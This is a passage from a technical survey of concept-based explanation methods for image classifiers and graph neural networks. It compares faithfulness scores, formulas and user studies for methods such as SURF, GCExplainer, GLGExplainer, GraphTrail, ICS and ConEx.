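With random importances, the class predicted by SURF's surrogate still matched the network's for 97.5% of the images, but its probabilities were badly wrong. Counting matching classes would not have revealed this error. Random concepts scored far higher than perfect ones on ConceptSHAP's test, but this depended on how Kumar and Ahuja trained the test's surrogate. With a different training loss, predictions from the random concepts matched the network's class only 6.1% of the time.

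SURF was the only measure to pass, partly because of how it was designed. It is the only one of the three that uses importances, and its formula matches the layer that supplied the perfect explanation. The check shows that SURF can detect randomised explanations, but not that it ranks realistic ones correctly.

### How seven concept methods scored

Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods, using a ResNet-50 network trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. Six of the methods found five concepts per class, while the sparse autoencoder learned 505 concepts shared across classes and used five at a time. Rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ordering of the classes matches the network's, where 1 means the orders are the same and about 0 means they are unrelated.

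| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same class chosen | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

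Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. The fully random explanation in their earlier check had a logit error of 3.17, so four of the seven methods did no better than random on that measure. Even with the sparse autoencoder, almost a fifth of the probability would have to move between classes to match the network's output.

They give two main reasons. First, most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts work badly on other images. Second, most either don't require the concepts to account for the logits or meet that requirement only by including a remainder that users can't interpret.

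Part of the error may come from the importances. ICE uses TCAV scores, which are shares between 0 and 1 and aren't meant to be multiplied into logits. CRAFT chose the network's class for 90.6% of the images, yet its probability error was almost as high as for random concepts. This would be expected if its importances ranked the concepts sensibly but were far too small. For MCD and HU-MCD, which describe each concept with several directions, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the network's own final weights, which gives these methods an advantage. The scale of the importances can't explain all of the error, though, because multiplying them all by the same number wouldn't change the rank correlation, which was low for every method.

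The sparse autoencoder also did best on the task of estimating age from photographs of faces. Its surrogate's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO. MCD did best on predicting facial attributes. On VGG11, another object-recognition network, the sparse autoencoder's probability error rose to 0.567, so its result on ResNet-50 may not hold for other networks.

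Using more concepts didn't reliably help. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many, whereas an earlier deletion test had favoured HU-MCD.

### What a version for GNNs would need

SURF tests only image models, and only their final layer. Applying it to GCExplainer's node classifiers should be fairly easy, because GCExplainer clusters the last message-passing layer and only one linear layer follows it. GCExplainer has no importances, but one could calculate them from the cluster centres. If node $v$ belongs to cluster $c$ with centre $\mu_c$, the surrogate's output for class $i$ would be

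$$\hat{y}_i = w_i \cdot \mu_c + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the final layer's weights and constant. The surrogate would give every node in a cluster the same output, and its error for node $v$ would be

$$y_i - \hat{y}_i = w_i \cdot (h_v - \mu_c).$$

K-means keeps $h_v - \mu_c$ short, but it weights all directions equally, regardless of how much they affect the final layer's output. In the toy case, node 3 has a score of −1.5 and the centre of its cluster has a score of 0.5, so the surrogate would wrongly predict "house". A large cluster could still have a small error if its nodes differed only in directions that didn't affect that output.

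Graph classification would be harder. SURF can add up contributions from different positions in an image, and it could do the same with nodes if the GNN used sum or mean pooling. But GCExplainer's graph classifiers used max pooling, so the contributions of individual nodes don't add up to the output.

Even a perfect score would cover only the model's last step and leave message passing unexplained. Kumar and Ahuja say that SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the path from those layers to the output isn't linear.

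### Do the same concepts come back?

If an extraction method finds different concepts each time it runs on the same model, the set from any one run is unlikely to be the definitive list of what the model uses. Magister and colleagues noticed that GCExplainer's clusters vary between runs, with little effect on completeness. Similar completeness scores don't show that the concepts are the same, because two runs could divide the base graph of BA-Shapes quite differently and still produce concepts that predict the labels equally well.

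Retraining the GNN adds variation. Magister and Liò measured the completeness of concepts from repeatedly trained GNNs on Tree-Cycles. For one standard type, completeness averaged 77.5%, with an interval from 57.5% to 97.5%. The GNNs also differed in accuracy, so some of this variation may reflect differences in what they learned.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Bhalla and colleagues reply that such differences can be harmless when a concept is a curve or surface in representation space rather than a single direction. In Llama, for example, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle.

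A circle has no natural set of directions. An autoencoder that learns up, down, left and right can rebuild any point on the circle by combining at most two of them with positive weights. Another autoencoder could learn the four diagonals and rebuild the circle equally well, even though the two have no direction in common.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that autoencoders often divide such shapes inefficiently. Some features respond to small pieces of the shape, while others largely repeat each other. The researchers therefore look for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, and treat each group as one object. On artificial data, these groups matched the shapes the researchers had put in.

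This reply explains how instability can arise, but it doesn't show that most of the observed differences are harmless. That would require showing that groups from different runs describe the same shapes. The reply also weakens the case for using individual concepts as explanations, because Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting one direction at a time can suggest a meaning that isn't there. GCExplainer could have the same problem if the GNN represents base-graph nodes along a continuous scale, such as their number of neighbours. K-means would have to cut the scale somewhere, and the cuts could differ between runs.

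There is less evidence on how concepts change with the training data. Class-specific concepts perform poorly on images from other classes, which suggests that the choice of data matters a great deal.

### Concept Graph Networks

Another approach is to build a GNN that has to predict through its concepts. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* that post-hoc surrogates may not reflect a GNN's real reasoning because they only approximate it.

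Magister and colleagues built such a network, the Concept Graph Network, in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*. Its concept layer sits between message passing and the prediction. The layer applies a softmax to each node's representation, turning its numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and divides these by the largest share. The result $q$ goes to a small network that predicts the label and provides logical rules. For graph classification, the Concept Graph Network first averages $q$ over all nodes.

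The concept shown to users is a rounded version of $q$. For the representation $(2.2, 1.8)$, the softmax gives about $(0.60, 0.40)$, and dividing by 0.60 gives $(1, 0.67)$. With a threshold of 0.5, the code is $(1, 1)$. (The paper's example omits the division and gets $(1, 0)$.) But the network predicts from the unrounded values, so two nodes with the same code can get different labels.

Magister and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of ordinary GNNs, except on Tree-Cycles, where it was about eight percentage points higher. The rules were at least 90% accurate on all the synthetic datasets and averaged fewer than three terms. One rule is that a node is in the middle of a house if its concept is "middle, near the attaching edge" or "middle, far from the attaching edge".

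The best evidence that these networks use their concepts comes from changing the concepts assigned to nodes. If a person notices that the network has assigned a ring node to the concept "grid node", they can replace the node's $q$ with the code for "ring node" and rerun the prediction. Such corrections raised accuracy to over 98% on most of the synthetic datasets, though accuracy rose more gradually on BA-Community. On the real datasets, fewer than ten corrections raised accuracy by up to about ten percentage points. These gains depend on people knowing the right concept, so they don't show that the original concepts were correct.

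### Message passing with concepts

Concept Graph Networks still leave message passing unexplained. Magister and Liò therefore use concepts inside each message-passing layer. Their layer combines a node's ordinary representation $u_i$ with its concept vector $q_i$, using the same weights $W$ for both:

$$h_i = (1 - \eta)\, u_i W + \eta\, q_i W.$$

It then gives the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight

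$$w_{ij} = (1 - \gamma)\, \tilde{A}_{ij} + \gamma\, \alpha_{ij},$$

where $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ depends only on the graph's structure and $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight calculated from the two nodes' concepts. The network learns $\eta$ and $\gamma$, and a penalty encourages both to stay near 0.8. After adding up the messages, the layer turns the result into a new concept vector. A "pure" version leaves out $u_i$, so everything after the first layer has to pass through concept vectors.

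The table gives accuracy in percent. Magister and Liò added a softmax to the graph convolutional network, a standard type of GNN, so that they could extract concepts from it. The last column gives the accuracy of the GNNs used in GCExplainer's original evaluation, which did not have the added softmax.

| Dataset | Concept convolution | Pure version | Standard GNN with softmax | GCExplainer's GNN |
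|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| BA-Community | 69.6 | 82.7 | 70.6 | 95.2 or 99.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7 | 97.0 | 84.6 | 95.5 |
| Grid-House | 55.4 | 55.5 | 63.0 | – |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 86.9 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 87.6 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 89.9 |

Magister and Liò say that their layer outperforms the standard GNN on all the synthetic datasets, but their own figures contradict this for BA-Community and Grid-House. The older GNNs without the softmax were also far more accurate on BA-Community and Mutagenicity. The softmax may not be the only reason, since the training setups differed, but the results don't show that predicting through concepts doesn't reduce accuracy.

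One example suggests that the concept codes don't contain everything the layer uses. A node at the bottom of a house had three neighbours with the same concept code, two in the house and one in the base graph. The layer gave them attention weights of 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. It calculates these weights from the concept vectors alone, so the differences must come from the decimals lost when the vectors are rounded to codes. The attention weights had little influence on the result because $\gamma$ was only 0.10 in that layer.

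### The graph concept bottleneck

Niu and colleagues choose the concepts before training the GNN:

1. They list the neighbourhood patterns in all the training graphs. A pattern might be a carbon atom with two carbon neighbours and one oxygen neighbour, and larger patterns also include the neighbours' neighbours.
2. They keep the patterns that reveal most about the class labels.
3. They give each graph a score for each remaining pattern, based on how often the pattern occurs. In the simplest version, a graph with three patterns that occur 3, 4 and 0 times gets scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0, because they divide the counts by the length of the vector $(3, 4, 0)$, which is 5.
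4. They train the GNN to predict these scores, and a linear layer to predict the label from them. A penalty keeps most of the linear layer's weights at or near zero.

In the full version, a language model that treats patterns as words and graphs as sentences makes the scores reflect similarities between patterns.

The label is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so explaining the last step requires no surrogate. Each concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight. But the GNN learns to predict the concepts and the labels at the same time, so it could encode other information in a concept's score that helps predict the label. The contributions would still add up exactly, but the score would no longer measure only the concept it is named after.

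Niu and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy across several benchmark datasets. On MUTAG, they list an ordinary GNN at 89.4% and GNNExplainer at 66.5%. GNNExplainer is a post-hoc method and doesn't change a model's predictions, so 66.5% can't be the accuracy of the GNN it explains.

The bottleneck selects patterns from the data and trains a new GNN to use them, so unlike GCExplainer, it can't show which patterns an existing GNN has learned.

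## Can local and global explanations be combined?

Post-hoc methods can combine local and global explanations without retraining the model. Some group local explanations into concepts. Others start with concepts and score each one on a single input. The grouping examples below are for GNNs, and the scoring examples are for image models.

### From subgraphs to a formula

GNNExplainer's class prototypes already merge local explanations, but they give only one pattern per class. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, introduced GLGExplainer, which produces a logical formula for each class and can include several patterns in it:

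1. Explain. PGExplainer gives the edges of every graph a weight. Dropping the edges with low weights leaves one or more separate pieces, and each piece counts as a local explanation.
2. Embed. A second GNN turns each piece into a vector of 10 numbers.
3. Cluster. GLGExplainer learns a few reference points among these vectors, called prototypes, and assigns each piece to the closest one. Each prototype stands for a concept.
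4. Combine. A small network learns to predict the original GNN's label from the list of concepts present in a graph. The combinations for which it predicts a class make up the formula for that class.

In the third step, a piece with vector $e$ first gets a share in each prototype $p_i$:

$$d(p_i, e) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\lVert e - p_i \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert e - p_i \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

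where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 0.1 and 4, the values of $s_i$ are about 11 and 1.25, so the shares are 90% and 10%. GLGExplainer then rounds them to 1 and 0. Without this rounding, the small network still matched the GNN well, but the formulas were less than half as faithful.

The second GNN, the prototypes and the small network train together, mainly to reproduce the original GNN's labels. Unlike GCExplainer's concepts, these concepts therefore don't come from the original GNN's representations. Two subgraphs can share a concept simply because treating them alike helps to predict those labels.

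For Mutagenicity, GLGExplainer learned two concepts. $P_1$ contains NO₂ groups and $P_0$ contains everything else. The formulas were

$$\text{mutagenic} \iff P_1 \lor (P_0 \land P_1), \qquad \text{not mutagenic} \iff P_0.$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and any concept missing from a clause must be absent from the graph. A molecule is therefore mutagenic if it contains NO₂, whatever else it contains.

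Azzolin and colleagues also built a dataset called BAMultiShapes, in which random graphs contain houses, grids and wheels. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three motifs, and to class 0 otherwise. The learned formula also put graphs with all three motifs in class 1. This contradicts the dataset's labels but matches the GNN's behaviour, since the GNN had misclassified every training graph with all three motifs. With only local explanations, a reader would have had to infer this rule from individual subgraphs.

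The table gives the results on test graphs. Fidelity is the share of graphs for which the small network and the original GNN predict the same label. Formula accuracy is the share for which the formula's output matches the dataset's label. The hospital dataset records face-to-face contacts on a ward, and the GNN has to distinguish doctors from nurses.

| Dataset | GNN accuracy | Fidelity | Formula accuracy | Purity |
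|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Hospital contacts | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Purity here is the share of a concept's pieces that have its most common label, so the best score is 1, unlike in GCExplainer, where it is 0. The perfect score on Mutagenicity is less impressive than it looks because pieces that match no known motif all get the label "Others", so a cluster of very different fragments can count as pure.

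High fidelity doesn't guarantee understandable concepts either. On validation graphs from BAMultiShapes, reducing the number of prototypes from eight to two lowered purity from 0.91 to 0.42, but fidelity only fell from 0.95 to 0.93. A formula with two concepts could hardly express a rule about three motifs, so the second GNN had probably sorted the pieces partly by the class they indicated, leaving less of the classification to the formula.

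### GraphTrail's objection

Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024) object in *GRAPHTRAIL* that GLGExplainer depends on explanations that each cover only one graph. If PGExplainer selects the wrong edges, GLGExplainer builds its concepts from them. If PGExplainer selects different edges after training on a different sample, the formula may change too.

Armgaan and colleagues also object to how GLGExplainer makes its formulas readable. Each concept is a cluster of subgraphs, but the reader sees only one representative. When they inspected random members of the clusters, they found quite different subgraphs in the same cluster and similar ones in different clusters.

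GraphTrail builds concepts without a local explainer. It uses computation trees, which record how messages reach a node. The node is the root, its neighbours form the next level, and their neighbours form the level below. A node can appear more than once, because messages can return to where they started.

Trees are a natural unit because the GNN can't distinguish two nodes with identical trees. Suppose all nodes have the same features. A node in a triangle has two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours. The same is true of a node in a six-node ring, so both nodes have the same tree and get the same representation. A graph with $n$ nodes also has only $n$ trees, compared with up to $2^n$ subgraphs.

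GraphTrail turns the trees into a formula as follows:

1. List the distinct trees in the dataset and count how often each occurs in each graph.
2. Estimate each tree's Shapley value, its average contribution to the GNN's performance when combined with different sets of other trees.
3. Keep the $k$ trees with the highest values.
4. Search for a short formula that reproduces the GNN's labels from the presence or absence of these trees, using "and", "or", "not" and "exactly one of".
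5. Display each tree as the neighbourhood that most often produces it.

The second step is fast because the GNN doesn't have to pass messages again. With sum pooling, the representation of graph $G$ using only the trees in a set $S$ is

$$h_G^S = \sum_{i \in S} n_i(G)\, h_i,$$

where $n_i(G)$ is the number of times tree $i$ occurs and $h_i$ is the representation of its root. Leaving out a tree that occurs twice simply subtracts $2h_i$. The remaining nodes keep their original representations, but the sum may still be unlike anything the GNN saw in training.

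A more serious problem is that the Shapley values measure how well the GNN predicts the true labels. A pattern that regularly misleads the GNN could therefore rank low and be left out of the formula, even though the GNN relies on it.

### How much GraphTrail improves

The table shows how often each formula agreed with the GNN, averaged over three runs. For the fourth column, Armgaan and colleagues replaced each of GLGExplainer's clusters with the representative subgraph a reader would see, and counted the concept as present only if a graph contained that exact subgraph.

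| Dataset | GLGExplainer, 2022 fidelity | GLGExplainer rerun | Rerun, as displayed | GraphTrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| MUTAG | – | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| NCI1 | – | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Fidelity falls on every dataset in the fourth column, which supports the objection about representatives. The score of 0.00 is odd, because always predicting one class would usually agree with the GNN on some graphs. Perhaps every graph satisfied either both classes' formulas or neither.

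It is less clear why the rerun scored so far below the original. For Mutagenicity, Armgaan and colleagues suspect data leakage. PGExplainer's published code trains only on graphs that contain NO₂ or NH₂, so knowledge of the expected answer could influence the explanations. When they trained on all the graphs, the explanations became more varied and GLGExplainer did worse. Azzolin and colleagues also chose the Mutagenicity threshold by how well the selected edges matched the known motif, which further helped GLGExplainer.

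This doesn't explain the gap on BAMultiShapes. Armgaan and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the original local explanations, that the settings weren't disclosed, and that GLGExplainer's developers didn't reply to their email. However, the appendix to the 2022 paper lists the PGExplainer settings for BAMultiShapes. The original experiment also explained a more accurate GNN, a graph convolutional network with a test accuracy of 0.99. The same type of network reached at most 0.83 in the GraphTrail experiments.

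GraphTrail had higher fidelity than GLGExplainer in every comparison across GNN types and pooling methods. Its one perfect score, on BAMultiShapes with an attention network, means little because that network classified only half the graphs correctly. The network may have given every graph the same label, which a trivial formula could reproduce.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dropping the local explainer, because GraphTrail changes both the concepts and the formula search. The choice of trees clearly matters, since GraphTrail's fidelity fell from 0.86 to 0.54 on BAMultiShapes and from 0.72 to 0.55 on Mutagenicity when the trees were chosen at random. The evidence that GraphTrail is more stable is weaker, because the two methods' fidelity varied by similar amounts between runs on BAMultiShapes and MUTAG.

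Even GraphTrail's formula disagrees with the GNN on 28% of the molecules in Mutagenicity. Armgaan and colleagues report that the formula contains six of eight chemical groups known to indicate mutagenicity, but two of the six are only possible extensions of structures in it. Neither method's formulas can express how many times a concept occurs.

The displayed subgraphs can also be misleading. If a triangle and a six-node ring produce the same trees, the formula has the same fidelity whichever one is shown, although a chemist would read them very differently. Displaying the trees would be more accurate, but Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that people find them harder to understand.

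### From concepts to single images

Schrouff and colleagues used Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) to score the concepts "striped" and "horse" on single photographs. ICS relies on concepts that people supply, not on concepts found by clustering. Unlike TCAV, it takes into account how much a concept affects the prediction.

ICS compares an image's representation $h$ with the representation $h'$ of a baseline, such as a blank image. For a concept direction $v_C$ of length 1 and a predicted probability $f_c$, the score is

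$$\mathrm{ICS} = \big((h - h') \cdot v_C\big) \int_0^1 \nabla f_c\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big) \cdot v_C \; d\alpha.$$

The first factor measures how much the image differs from the baseline in the concept's direction. The integral averages the model's sensitivity to that direction along the path from the baseline to the image.

The difference from TCAV is easiest to see in the last layer of a network with two classes. If the baseline gives both classes a probability of 0.5, the formula becomes

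$$\mathrm{ICS} = \cos^2(v_C, w)\,(p - 0.5),$$

where $w$ contains the last layer's weights and $p$ is the predicted probability. Suppose $p = 0.9$. A concept whose direction matches the weights exactly scores 0.4. One that is almost unrelated, with a cosine of 0.01, scores 0.00004. TCAV gives both concepts the maximum score of 1, because a step in either direction raises the class score for every image.

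TCAV wrongly rated colour as significant in the experiment with coloured bars. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed that the network hardly used colour, since changing a bar's colour changed the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average. Even so, a simple classifier could read the colour perfectly from all three layers. ICS gave colour a score near 0, and it gave orientation a score of about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

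TCAV was also unstable. An irrelevant concept's score could flip between 0 and 1 when the researchers resampled the pictures that defined it. For basketball photographs, TCAV gave high scores to the players' perceived race (0.91) and gender (0.85), whereas their ICS scores were indistinguishable from those of random concepts. Schrouff and colleagues caution that the ICS result doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

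ICS can also miss a concept that matters. In larger networks, a small set of example pictures may not determine the concept's direction well, which shrinks the score towards zero. In the bars experiment, using too few pictures for the size of the representation reduced the contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%.

Scores also depend on the baseline. A white baseline image is supposed to contain no information, but the bars network classified it as vertical with 100% probability, so scores measured against it start from a confident prediction.

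### A user study without a local-only group

Schrouff and colleagues tested whether ICS helps people predict an image network's output. The 78 participants, who were machine-learning researchers and practitioners, each looked at 40 pictures and judged whether the network's top prediction would be "zebra". Everyone received basic information about the network and a few examples of its predictions.

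One group saw no explanation. Another saw a global explanation, which showed how six concepts such as "striped", "savannah" and "horse shape" scored across many zebra pictures. The third group saw the global explanation and the concept scores for the picture they were judging. In the table, a picture is "difficult" if fewer than 80% of participants agreed on whether to call it a zebra.

| Explanation | Participants | All pictures | Network correct | Network wrong | Difficult pictures |
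|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Global | 28 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Global and local | 23 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Participants given both explanations predicted the network's output correctly on about five more pictures out of 40 than participants given none. They also agreed with one another much more often. The global explanation alone didn't help and may have hurt slightly ($p = 0.03$, without correction for multiple tests).

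The study can't show that the combination is better than a local explanation alone, because no group saw only local scores. But some participants reported weighting the local scores by the global ones, so they may have benefited from having both.

The local scores also nearly gave away the answer. ICS is calculated from the network's output for the picture, and the instructions explained that positive scores made "zebra" more likely and negative ones less likely. In one example, a cross between a zebra and a donkey, every concept scored zero and the network didn't predict "zebra". A participant could use such a pattern to guess the network's prediction without understanding the reason for it. Alqaraawi and colleagues avoided this problem in their saliency experiment by withholding the saliency map for the new photograph.

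The task may also have disadvantaged global explanations, because many of the pictures were unusual cases, where knowing what the network does on average is least useful. Schrouff and colleagues found no significant improvement on pictures that the network got wrong, which are often the ones people most need to understand. Some participants wondered whether the six concepts left something out, and whether a score of zero meant "not zebra".

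### ConEx: maps with named concepts

*ConEx* removes the need for people to choose concepts and collect example pictures. It combines concepts with saliency maps for image networks, but like ICS, it doesn't find concepts by clustering the network's representations:

1. The language model GPT-4o suggests visual features for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill.
2. A segmentation model looks for these features in the class's images. ConEx keeps those that appear often enough and cover enough of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for the ImageNet photographs.
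3. For each concept, ConEx averages the network's representations of 100 image segments that show it and subtracts the average for 100 segments that show other concepts. The result is the concept's direction.
4. For a new image, it uses this direction to map where the network detects the concept, and multiplies the result by a saliency map of what mattered for the prediction.
5. It weights each concept by how much the prediction weakens when the concept's region is set to zero, then adds up the maps.

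Leaving out a small constant, the weight of concept $k$ in image $x$ is

$$w_k = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus k)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the class and $p(x \setminus k)$ is the probability without the concept's region. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. Averaging the concept maps over many images gives a global ranking of concepts for each class.

The main faithfulness tests restore or delete the pixels that a map marks as most important. A faithful map should raise the probability quickly when pixels return (a high insertion score) and lower it quickly when they disappear (a low deletion score). The developers also inserted other saliency methods into ConEx, which makes it possible to compare each method with and without concepts. These are the scores for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet:

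| Saliency method | Insertion alone | Insertion with ConEx | Deletion alone | Deletion with ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| IIA | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |

This is the most direct evidence that combining the two kinds of explanation can improve faithfulness scores. The gain is large for SHAP and small for IIA, which scored best of the three methods when used alone. ConEx's standard version, which uses layer-wise relevance propagation, another saliency method, scored 59.21 for insertion and 8.34 for deletion.

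ConEx chooses its concept weights by deleting regions and measuring the drop in probability, so a test that also deletes pixels favours it. Deleting pixels can also produce out-of-distribution images. A benchmark with artificial birds reduces this problem by removing whole parts, such as a beak or a wing. ConEx scored 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrast between classes, compared with 0.76, 0.61 and 0.88 for the best competing method on each measure.

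A study with 58 participants compared ConEx with ACE and MCD, which both extract concepts without labels. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates. They could choose up to three, or none.

| Method | Correct match | Concepts recognised | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
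| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

People matched ConEx's concepts more accurately, described them more consistently, and used more distinct descriptions for different concepts. This is partly expected, because every ConEx concept starts as a phrase people can understand. The study didn't ask participants to predict the network's output or compare ConEx with an ordinary saliency map, so it doesn't show that the combination helps people understand the network.

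Starting from words also limits ConEx, because if a network relies on a texture that GPT-4o doesn't mention, no concept will represent it. For vision transformers, a common alternative to convolutional networks, ConEx provides global rankings but no local maps.

### What a combination removes and what it inherits

Grouping local explanations into concepts can remove harmless variation between runs. A local explainer may select a different one of a molecule's two nitro groups each time, but both belong to the concept "nitro group", so the formula stays the same. But if the explainer always selects a carbon ring that the GNN ignores, grouping will turn that mistake into a concept.

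A formula can also give the absence of a substructure as a reason, which no single subgraph can show. For example, GLGExplainer's formula for non-mutagenic molecules requires that NO₂ be absent.

Scoring concepts on each input shows which ones mattered for a particular prediction, which GCExplainer doesn't do. But the scores can't reveal a pattern outside the set of concepts, while a local explainer that searches the input directly isn't limited to that set.

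Combining methods also makes failures harder to trace. Azzolin and colleagues suggest using GLGExplainer's fidelity to judge the local explanations it starts from. But low fidelity could also result from poor embeddings, too few prototypes or a formula that can't express counts. And the BAMultiShapes results with two prototypes show that fidelity can stay high even when the concepts are badly mixed.
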